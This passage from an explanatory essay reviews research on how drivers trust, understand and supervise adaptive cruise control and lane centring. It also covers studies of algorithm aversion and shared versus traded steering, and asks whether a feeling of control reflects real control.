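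Real systems leave the driver less time than this. The 2010 edition also limits how quickly automatic braking may build up, to an average of 2.5 m/s² per second, so that passengers don't feel a jolt. If the braking builds up steadily at that rate, it takes 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, which cuts the driver's 4.3 seconds to about 3.0 and the 2.0 seconds to about 1.3, not counting any sensor delay. But a system that is allowed to brake harder as the car slows down would restore some of that time, and many cars with ACC also have separate automatic emergency braking.

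### Trust grows with ordinary driving

How well a driver uses those seconds may depend on their trust in the system, their understanding of it and their attention to the road. Experiments show that these three can change separately, though discussions of ACC often treat them as a single problem.

Trust grows fastest at the start. Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, asked 15 drivers who had never used ACC to read the owner's manual and then drive the same route ten times over two months. Trust followed the power law of learning:

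trust after n trips = a × nᵇ

Here a is the level of trust after the first trip and b determines how fast trust grows. Each doubling of experience raises trust by the same proportion, so the second trip has the same proportional effect as trips six to ten together. If b were 0.1, each doubling would add about 7 per cent. In the study, trust levelled off after the fifth trip, which was about three and a half hours or 185 kilometres of driving. Few drivers will meet an emergency in that time, so their trust probably settles at a level based on how well ACC handles ordinary traffic.

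What people hear about the system beforehand matters too. Beggiato and Krems tested this in a driving simulator experiment, published in 2013 and described in Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*. They gave each of 51 people one of three descriptions of the same ACC system. Everyone then drove the same 56 kilometres of motorway three times within six weeks while doing a visual task on a screen. The researchers assumed that drivers who expected trouble would do less of the screen task.

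| Description | Trust over the three drives | Attention to difficult situations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Rose steadily | Drivers cut back on the screen task in advance |
| Idealised, leaving out real problems | Fell steadily | Drivers cut back only after meeting a problem once |
| Too critical, adding problems that never occurred | Started lower, then rose | Drivers became less watchful from the second drive |

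All three groups used an identical system, so the differences in trust came from what drivers expected of it. The correct group met the same problems as the idealised group but did not lose trust. In this experiment, an honest description of the system's limits was better for both trust and attention, though carmakers might worry that it would put buyers off.

Trust can also stay too high when the system is unreliable. In *Designer Driving*, Kazi, Stanton and colleagues had 15 students drive a simulator with ACC on ten days. The ACC worked every day for some students, on half the days for others and never for the rest. When it failed, the car suddenly accelerated above 50 mph. Trust in the reliable system rose from moderate to quite high, but students whose system failed every day rated their trust as moderate throughout.

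Kazi and colleagues regard that as badly calibrated trust, and a system that always fails surely deserves less trust. But the groups were small, each daily trial with ACC lasted only five minutes, and the groups' ratings differed significantly on just one of the ten days. Some students may have chosen the middle of the scale because they were unsure. Their answers are better evidence that people are slow to judge a machine untrustworthy than that failures have no effect on trust.

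### Understanding does not always follow

The same students drew diagrams of how they thought ACC worked, using labels that the researchers supplied. A third of the diagrams included the label "anti-crash control", although the manual had said that this was not part of ACC. Students explained that the car had slowed down when it came up behind another one. This was a reasonable observation, but it does not show that ACC can prevent a crash. Some students who crashed wrote in their diaries that the anti-crash function had malfunctioned, explaining away the evidence that should have corrected their belief.

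In the reliable group, the diagrams stopped changing by about the fourth day, and trust settled by about the seventh. Experience can therefore make a driver more confident in a wrong idea of the system. The Asiana captain's belief that the autothrottle would always protect his speed may have formed similarly.

Drivers can also forget limits they once knew. All 15 people in Beggiato and colleagues' road study had read the manual, but they tended to forget the limits they never encountered. In the simulator, drivers with the overcritical description forgot the false warnings in the same way. This did not affect their safety, since those problems did not exist. But a driver has no easy way to tell a false warning from a true warning about something rare. Beggiato and colleagues recommend that the car remind drivers of its limits from time to time.

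The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers’ Mental Models* (2022) followed 39 people for six months after they bought their first car with ACC. On average, their understanding of the system improved, mainly because they learned more about what it couldn't do. By the end, they understood it better than drivers in an earlier study who had received minimal training, but less well than those who had received thorough training.

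The improvement came from drivers who already knew a good deal. Those who started with little knowledge did not improve, and some knew less at the end. One group had little knowledge but high confidence, which is the most worrying combination because such drivers have no reason to look anything up. However, the understanding scores did not predict how drivers handled difficult situations in a simulator at the end of the study. The researchers attributed this to the small sample, which the pandemic had reduced further.

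Drivers seem to learn more from encountering the limits of adaptive cruise control (ACC) than from driving a long way without encountering them. In AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS* (2023), 16 people who were new to ACC each had four simulator sessions about a week apart. The simulator could present half a dozen or so ordinary difficulties, such as slow traffic, and also rare ones, such as a car straddling two lanes. Drivers who encountered both kinds understood the system as well after one session as the others did after four. A carmaker or driving school could use a simulator to teach this lesson, which would be dangerous to teach on a motorway.

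In an NHTSA study of early buyers of ACC, only two participants understood the most important limit of the system in their own car, which was that it did not detect stopped vehicles. Participants' trust increased with experience, but they did not seem to become more complacent, and only one failed to respond to the system's alerts when a critical event exceeded its limits. These drivers mostly reacted well despite high trust and poor understanding, which is a good reason to measure attention separately from both.

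### What happens to attention

Stanton and Young (2005), in *Driver behaviour with adaptive cruise control*, compared driving with and without ACC in a simulator. ACC lowered drivers' workload and stress, as a convenience system should. It also lowered their situation awareness, or knowledge of what was happening around them, but did not change how much they trusted the vehicle or how far they felt in control.

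*How Does Adaptive Cruise Control Use Impact Driver Behaviors*, a review by Aldugom, Izen and colleagues (2025), describes a test-track experiment in which Rudin-Brown and Parker found a similar loss of attention. Eighteen experienced drivers followed another car while driving without ACC, with ACC set to a gap of 1.4 seconds, and with ACC set to 2.4 seconds. With ACC, they completed more of a secondary task, responded more slowly to hazards and wandered more within their lane. All three effects were stronger among drivers who scored high on sensation-seeking. Drivers trusted the system more after using it, and a simulated failure did not reduce that trust.

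Because the experimenters supplied the secondary task, the study shows how drivers use spare attention when given another task, but not how often they would seek out a distraction themselves. The slower response to hazards matters more, since it could use up part of the extra time that ACC's braking provides.

Studies on real roads are less consistent. Aldugom and colleagues cite several in which drivers with ACC looked at the road ahead less. But in one, by Morando and others, most glances away from the car's path still had to do with driving, and drivers used the car's own slowing as a cue to look up. Relying on this cue is sensible when ACC reacts to the car in front, but it fails when ACC does not respond to a stopped car ahead, because the driver feels no slowing.

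*Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini et al., 2015) describes a test of this situation. Twenty-six people, some of whom already used ACC, drove a simulator once with the system and once without it. In both drives they came upon a vehicle that had stopped in their lane. The risk of a collision was higher with ACC, both for experienced users and for newcomers.

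Among the users, the safety margin was strongly related to what they thought ACC would do about the stopped vehicle. Trust in the system had no detectable effect, most likely because someone who expects the car to brake waits for it to do so, whatever their general trust in it. *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible* (Seppelt and Lee, 2006) mentions an earlier experiment by Nilsson in which drivers failed to brake for a queue of stopped vehicles because they expected the car to do it. With so few participants, Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues could have missed a modest effect of trust. Still, their result suggests that carmakers should teach drivers what ACC does about stopped vehicles before trying to adjust their general trust in it.

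Warnings can help drivers supervise ACC. In another NHTSA study, ACC alerted drivers when a situation needed more braking than it could provide. With three of the four kinds of alert, drivers were no slower to brake in severe situations than people driving without ACC. Drivers were slower with the fourth, which combined a light, a sound, a vibrating seat and a pulse of the brakes, perhaps because so many signals at once took time to sort out. They still came no closer to a collision than drivers with the other alerts. However, a system can give this kind of warning only if it has detected the danger.

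### Cruise control alone and with automatic steering

Many cars now combine ACC with lane centring, which steers continuously to keep the car in its lane. This combination is partial driving automation, and it takes away steering, the remaining task that kept the driver's hands and eyes busy.

The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent people a Volvo S90 for four weeks and filmed them driving it. The car had ACC and Pilot Assist, Volvo's name for ACC with lane centring, and drivers could use either or neither. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) covers the first ten drivers. They were no more distracted with ACC alone than when driving manually, and sometimes less, but they became more distracted with Pilot Assist as the weeks went by.

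IIHS corrected *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) because the original figures were based on wrongly coded video. The correction states that drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month with Pilot Assist as at the beginning. However, the detailed results in *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) show that the 17 is a comparison with manual driving in the last two weeks. Compared with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks, the odds rose about tenfold. Both figures sound more dramatic than the behaviour, since hands-off time with Pilot Assist rose from 0.5 to 6.2 per cent. The 17 is also imprecise. With ten drivers, it could plausibly be anything from 3 to 88.

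The follow-up added two more groups, for 29 drivers in all. The researchers counted how often drivers were using a phone, pressing buttons, eating, grooming or doing something else with their hands and eyes. The table gives the percentage of motorway driving time, with the first two weeks before the arrow and the last two after it.

| Group | Manual driving | ACC alone | ACC with lane centring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
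| A (10 drivers) | 12.1 → 16.8 | 7.6 → 9.8 | 5.7 → 18.8 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8 → 9.6 | 14.7 → 16.3 | 7.4 → 24.7 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2 → 18.7 | 18.7 → 17.9 | 31.8 → 33.7 |

Distraction showed no consistent pattern with ACC alone. Group A was less distracted than in manual driving, group B became more distracted in the later weeks, and group C was about the same by the end. Groups A and B each spent less than an hour using ACC alone in the last two weeks, so their later figures are based on very little driving.

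With lane centring, all three groups became more distracted than in manual driving, although the difference in the last two weeks was statistically significant only for group B. Groups A and B were careful at first and then relaxed, while group C was highly distracted from the start. The researchers had told groups A and B about the system's limits, but their introduction for group C emphasised its benefits. That fits Beggiato and Krems's finding that people given an idealised description of a system were slower to watch for trouble. But group C also drove much more and had newer software, so the introduction may not be the reason it was distracted from the start.

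Drivers also chose when to switch the systems on. If they did so mostly on easy stretches of road, they may have felt free to do other things there even without automation. This problem affects the comparison over time within a group somewhat less than the comparison with manual driving, though drivers may also have changed where they used the system.

### Recent evidence and crashes

The follow-up, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, appeared in a journal in September 2025, but its data came from 2017 model-year cars driven between 2016 and 2019. Results might differ in newer cars that watch the driver's eyes with a camera.

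The 2025 review by Aldugom and colleagues, who work for the consultancy Exponent, covers a wider range of studies. Most found that drivers keep a longer time gap with ACC than without it, which should prevent some rear-end crashes. Findings on speed are mixed. In one study, people drove above the speed limit 95 per cent of the time with ACC and 77 per cent of the time without it. These drivers may be offsetting part of a safety benefit by driving faster, as taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes do by following more closely. The difference may also arise because people switch ACC on mainly where traffic is fast.

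Neither of these 2025 papers measures whether ACC changes the number of crashes. The crash reductions that Aldugom and colleagues cite come from collision warnings and automatic emergency braking. Many cars have these systems as well as ACC, so a lower crash rate among such cars would not show which system caused it. A fair test would need to compare similar cars and record when ACC was on. The evidence on ACC itself is about following distance, speed and attention. Some of it suggests that ACC makes driving safer and some suggests the opposite, so it doesn't settle whether drivers are safer overall.

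### Showing the limits

If drivers misjudge when ACC needs help, the car could show them continuously how close it is to its limit. Seppelt and Lee built a display for this purpose and tested it in a simulator with 24 drivers. It shows a yellow shape that changes with the position of the car ahead:

- The shape moves down as the time gap gets shorter.
- It grows taller as the time to collision falls. This is the distance to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing.
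- It grows wider as the gap closes faster.

The shape is a triangle, like a yield sign, when the driver is catching up with the car ahead or matching its speed. It becomes a trapezoid when the car ahead pulls away. Fixed dashed lines mark the hardest ACC can brake, in this case 0.28 g (about 2.7 m/s²). When the shape crosses them, the driver has to brake. In rain the colour fades as the sensor becomes less reliable, and the shape freezes if the sensor fails.

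In heavy traffic, where the car ahead repeatedly braked too hard for ACC to handle, drivers with the display braked sooner and more often. They had no collisions, while drivers without it had five. Their reaction times also stayed about the same as situations became more serious, whereas the other drivers reacted later in the worst cases.

The display made no measurable difference to how drivers coped with sensor failures in the rain. Drivers tended to switch ACC off when it rained, so few experienced a failure with it on. Switching it off was a sensible use of the system, even without help from the display.

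These drivers had good reason to keep watching the display. The researchers had told them about the braking limit and paid them a bonus for keeping the right distance, and each drive with ACC contained up to 44 failures, many of them slight. An owner who meets one serious failure a year might stop looking at the display long before it was needed. Seppelt and Lee suggest that informing drivers may work better than warning them, but they compared their display only with having no display, not with a warning. NHTSA's results suggest that warnings can work too, and a car could use both.

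A study for the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) found little sign that a constantly moving display of what the cruise control is tracking distracts drivers. Drivers looked at such displays about 2 per cent of the time, and no glance lasted longer than 0.73 seconds. The researchers recommended further tests in more complex traffic.

Tracking information could also help with the stopped car that ACC ignores. Seppelt and Lee's shape represents a car that the system has detected, so it would not show one that the system had missed or filtered out. The driver would have to notice that a car on the road was not on the display, which requires the attention to the road that ACC can reduce.

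## Does keeping part of the control make people better supervisors

In the Volvo field trial, two of the three groups of drivers became more distracted over the weeks when the car controlled both its steering and its speed. One possible remedy is to leave people part of the task, on the theory that they will then trust the machine, use it and supervise it better. These effects don't always occur together. People may be happy to use a machine but fail to step in when it goes wrong, or they may step in readily and make the result worse.

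### Willingness to use the machine

People often reject a computer's forecasts after seeing it make mistakes, even when they know it forecasts better than they do. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. It is not universal. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search* (2026), a study of AI-assisted search, also cites research in which people favoured algorithmic advice.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts. In the first experiment, 288 people predicted how 20 American high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. More accurate forecasts earned a larger bonus, up to $5. The participants learned that a statistical model using the same facts was wrong by 17.5 percentile points on average.

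Most participants had to choose at the start between the model's forecasts and their own. The experimenters varied what people could do with the model's forecasts if they chose them:

| Permitted changes to the model's forecasts | Share choosing the model |
| --- | --- |
| None | 32% |
| Any forecast, by up to 10 points | 76% |
| Ten of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% |

Another experiment, with 816 people online, tested tighter limits. Of those who could not change the forecasts, 47 per cent chose to use the model. The share was 71 per cent among those who could change each forecast by up to 10 points, 71 per cent with a limit of 5 points, and 68 per cent with a limit of 2. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people want some control over the forecast but are not very sensitive to how much.

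The model's average error was 17.5 points, so even a perfect adjustment within the 2-point limit would have brought a forecast only 2 points closer to the truth. People with this limit moved the forecasts by 1.33 points on average. The preference for forecasts they could modify may not be specific to machines, since people in a supplementary study were also more willing to use another person's forecasts if they could modify them.

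Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, using a different task and a newer kind of model. They asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time of day. The model's average error was 80 bicycles. People were again more likely to choose the model if they could adjust its forecasts, this time by up to 50 bicycles.

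Some participants also saw graphs of how each factor, such as temperature, affected the model's forecasts. The graphs made people slightly more willing to use the model, but the difference was not statistically significant. Control therefore seemed to matter more than explanation. However, only 180 participants chose whether to use the model, so the study could have missed a moderate effect from the graphs.

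Control over how a model works can help too. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) found that people were less averse to a model when they could select the algorithm used to train it, but not when they could change the factors it considered. Giving people control over both how the model worked and the final forecast reduced aversion no more than giving them either one.

Neither of these later studies tested a chatbot. People can normally edit or ignore a chatbot's answer, so the findings probably apply better to software whose output takes effect directly, such as a program that sets prices.

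### Whether the results improve

In most of these forecasting experiments, people who could adjust the model were more accurate than people who could not, mainly because more of them used it. One exception was an experiment in an early version of the paper by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which 1,040 people ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers. Among those who could change ten of the model's forecasts by any amount, 77 per cent chose the model, compared with 47 per cent of those who could change none. But the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because some people who chose the model changed its forecasts too much.

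In their last experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues had 818 people make ten forecasts of students' test results by an assigned method, and then choose a method for ten more. The average errors in the second round were:

| Chosen method | Average error (percentile points) |
| --- | --- |
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |
| Model, with unlimited changes | 20.3 |
| Model only | 18.2 |
| Model, with changes of up to 10 points | 17.9 |

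The last two figures do not differ significantly. People chose their own method, so more careful people may have favoured particular methods. Still, the results suggest that limited control made people more willing to accept the model's forecasts but did not noticeably improve them. This fits the wider evidence that people seldom improve on a machine that outperforms them.

The limit worked well here because the participants had no information that the model lacked. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a study of supply-chain companies in which experts' large adjustments made forecasts more accurate, while their small ones did not help. A tight limit would have blocked the useful adjustments. Someone who supervises a machine mainly to catch rare, serious errors also needs to be able to make large corrections.

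Bohlen and colleagues report that 68 of the 280 participants in the bicycle experiment did better than the model, and 67 of those had access to its forecasts. Each person made only 20 forecasts, so some of the 68 were probably lucky. Showing people which forecasts need correcting may also help. According to *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search*, DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues found in 2025 that warnings helped people adjust AI forecasts for unusual cases.

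Partial control may also make people too forgiving. After the first round of the last experiment, participants learned how large their errors had been. Those who could not change the model's forecasts became less satisfied with their method and less confident in it, but those who could change them did not, even though they had been no more accurate.

Dietvorst and colleagues consider this tolerance a benefit, which is true when the model performs better than its users. But a supervisor should lose confidence in a machine that keeps making serious mistakes. The experiments did not include a much worse model, so they don't show whether people with some control over such a model would stop using it.

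### Readiness to steer

Research on driving gives more direct evidence about when people intervene. Some cars have cooperative steering, which keeps lane centring on while the driver steers within the lane. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,260 owners of cars with partial driving automation. At the time, Ford and Nissan systems had cooperative steering, while General Motors and Tesla systems stopped centring the car when the driver steered.

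The owners watched videos of motorway driving, filmed from the driver's seat of a car of their own make with the automation on. In one, the road was clear. In another, the car passed a pickup truck towing a trailer, with their wheels touching the lane line. In a third, the truck and trailer also weaved in and out of their lane. Owners then said whether they would steer to one side and whether they would put their hands on the wheel. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) gives the answers of owners with cooperative steering relative to the others:

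| Intended action | Clear road | Steady truck | Weaving truck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steer to one side | 36% more likely | 26% more likely | 29% more likely |
| Keep hands off the wheel | Similar | 40% less likely | 48% less likely |

Mueller suggests that drivers may be reluctant to steer if they have to keep reactivating the system. The Tesla system stayed off until the driver switched it on again. The General Motors system could resume by itself, but only after the driver returned to the centre of the lane and stopped steering, and sometimes after a delay.

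The survey measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do on the road. It also compared owners of Fords and Nissans with owners of General Motors cars and Teslas, and people who buy Fords and Nissans may already be more cautious. Hands-free driving is unlikely to explain the difference, because each group included one make that allowed it (Ford and General Motors) and one that did not (Nissan and Tesla).

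Most owners of each of the four makes believed their car had cooperative steering, whether or not it did, so those beliefs alone can't explain the difference in their answers. Drivers may instead have learned a habit of steering, or of leaving the wheel alone, without noticing how the system encouraged it.

### Sharing the wheel or taking turns

Cooperative steering is close to shared control, and researchers disagree about whether cars should use it. De Winter and colleagues published a debate based on ten years of their lectures. Abbink defends haptic shared control, which the driver feels as forces on the steering wheel. De Winter defends traded control, and Petermeijer looks for a resolution.

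Abbink argues that drivers who have to be ready to intervene at any moment should stay physically involved, so that they can feel what the automation is doing and correct it without switching it off. In a simulator study that Abbink cites, a sensor failed silently just before a bend. Drivers who were sharing the steering stayed in their lane, while all those who had handed it over left the road. Abbink would accept traded control once the automation is reliable enough for carmakers to take responsibility while it is on. This position follows the rule that people should be responsible only for what they can control.

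De Winter replies that keeping the driver involved also preserves the driver's mistakes. His best evidence is a simulator experiment on steering to avoid a pedestrian. From its results, he estimated how many collisions would occur in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly 99 per cent of the time and into oncoming traffic the rest of the time:

| Who steers | Expected collisions |
| --- | --- |
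| Automation alone | 10 |
| Driver and automation, with strong guidance | 55 |
| Driver and automation, with weak guidance | 228 |

The estimate covers only real emergencies, so it leaves out crashes that the automation might cause by swerving for no reason. Abbink also objects that emergency systems do things drivers can't do in time, so they don't belong in a debate about tasks that either could perform. De Winter thinks this excludes the best examples of traded control. The experiment is good evidence for letting a car steer itself when a driver would be too late, but it doesn't show whether the driver or the car should steer in normal driving.

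De Winter says shared steering brings little benefit in ordinary driving. In one simulator study, drivers averaged 7.4 centimetres from the centre of the lane with shared steering and 8.7 centimetres without it. They also drove faster with it, at 113 km/h instead of 106, an example of behavioural adaptation.

Petermeijer and his colleagues hypothesise that the choice depends on how much warning the automation can give. On a simple road, where it can detect its limits early and give the driver plenty of time, traded control should work better. Shared control should be better in more complicated surroundings, where the automation may fail unexpectedly, because the driver can correct it at once. This seems sensible, but few experiments have compared the two directly.

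Petermeijer also warns that drivers may keep their hands on the wheel while their minds wander. The Volvo trial supports this worry, because De Winter classes the car's Pilot Assist system as a form of haptic shared control. Experimental systems may involve the driver more continuously than Pilot Assist, but most of the evidence for them comes from simulators.

### A test with silent failures

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared shared and traded steering in a simulator. The 24 drivers, aged 23 to 36, came from the student and research community at Delft University of Technology. The car travelled along a country road at a fixed 50 km/h and overtook slower vehicles despite oncoming traffic. The drivers controlled only the steering.

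Each driver made one trip with manual steering, four with shared steering and four with traded steering. With traded steering, the automation gave up control when the driver turned the wheel with more than a slight force. It began to take over again once the driver had eased off for more than a second.

In every automated trip, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning and would have hit them if the driver had not intervened. The drivers knew that the system could make dangerous mistakes. The researchers found four significant differences, given here in standard deviations:

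| Measure | Shared steering compared with traded |
| --- | --- |
| Reaction time | 1.33 shorter |
| Number of interventions | 1.37 higher |
| Strongest force on the wheel | 0.57 lower |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | 0.35 longer |

The large differences in reaction time and interventions are hard to interpret, because the researchers detected a driver's response differently in the two versions. They looked for the driver pushing against the automation with shared steering and taking over with traded steering. Time to collision, which they measured the same way in both, also favoured shared steering, but by less.

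After each trip, drivers rated how much in control they felt on a scale from 1 to 10. Ratings for control, safety and trust were all higher with shared steering. Drivers who reacted more slowly tended to feel more in control, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The researchers detected no relation between how much in control drivers felt and how close they came to hitting the motorcyclist.

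George and colleagues suggest that drivers who react late may feel more in control because they have to make a larger correction. They also consider complacency, in which drivers who feel in control pay less attention and react later, but they doubt it because shared steering produced both faster reactions and a stronger feeling of control. However, their analysis had already allowed for the difference between the two versions, so complacency could still explain the link between feeling in control and reacting late within each version. The link could also be due to chance, since they tested 15 such links with only 24 people.

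Drivers were also more likely to say that the car understood their intentions when the automation's steering conflicted less with their own, even though the automation followed a prerecorded path and did not respond to anyone's intentions. A carmaker could therefore make drivers feel understood just by adjusting how the steering wheel feels.

### The feeling of control without the substance

If people will accept a model because they can change its forecasts by two points, designers could win their trust while giving them almost no power. Some designers already treat the feeling of control as a goal. Oetermann, Dautzenberg and colleagues (2022), in *EMMI*, describe a German research project on highly automated cars that aims to restore this feeling by letting users guide the car indirectly. They cite research in which people trusted automation more when they could override it, even if they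 never did.

The project has good reason not to hand over the steering wheel, because someone who has not been following the road may steer dangerously. Indirect guidance can also give people real influence if the car acts on their wishes. But someone who can tell a car to change lanes cannot necessarily prevent a crash, so that ability should not make them responsible for one.

Offering people only a little control is not necessarily deceptive. Dietvorst and colleagues told participants exactly how much they could change and had them type out the rule. The participants accepted the model knowing this limit, and most benefited. The objection is stronger when people misjudge how much control they have, as most of the General Motors and Tesla owners in the survey did with their steering.

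It is also stronger when an organisation uses a small power to justify a large responsibility. Suppose a bank lets a loan officer change a computer's credit score by two points and then blames the officer for a bad loan. The bank could fairly hold the officer responsible only for those two points.

A feeling of control can be justified even when the machine makes mistakes. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, analysed interviews with 99 people who used Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" Beta, which required constant supervision. In 26 instances, drivers described feeling safe about how the car braked, although in seven of these it had not braked as they wanted. Two drivers said they felt safe because they could quickly take over. One almost always kept a foot on the accelerator to override sudden braking. This driver may have had real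 control, but an interview can't show whether they would react quickly enough.

To separate the feeling of control from actual control, researchers would have to vary them independently. They could give one group a control that works fully, another a control with tight limits, and a third a control that does nothing, and then make the machine fail at chosen moments. If all three groups felt equally in control but only the first prevented the harm, the feeling would be a poor guide to actual control. The researchers would also need to run the machine without a person to check whether people's interventions improved the result.

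Another test would be to make the model worse. If people allowed a token adjustment accepted a bad model as readily as a good one, the adjustment would be making them compliant without making them better supervisors.

A carmaker could test whether cooperative steering makes drivers readier to intervene. It would randomly set some cars of the same model to keep lane centring on when the driver steers, and others to switch it off, then record what drivers did over several months when the system made mistakes. This would avoid the main weaknesses of the owner survey, which relied on stated intentions and compared different makes.
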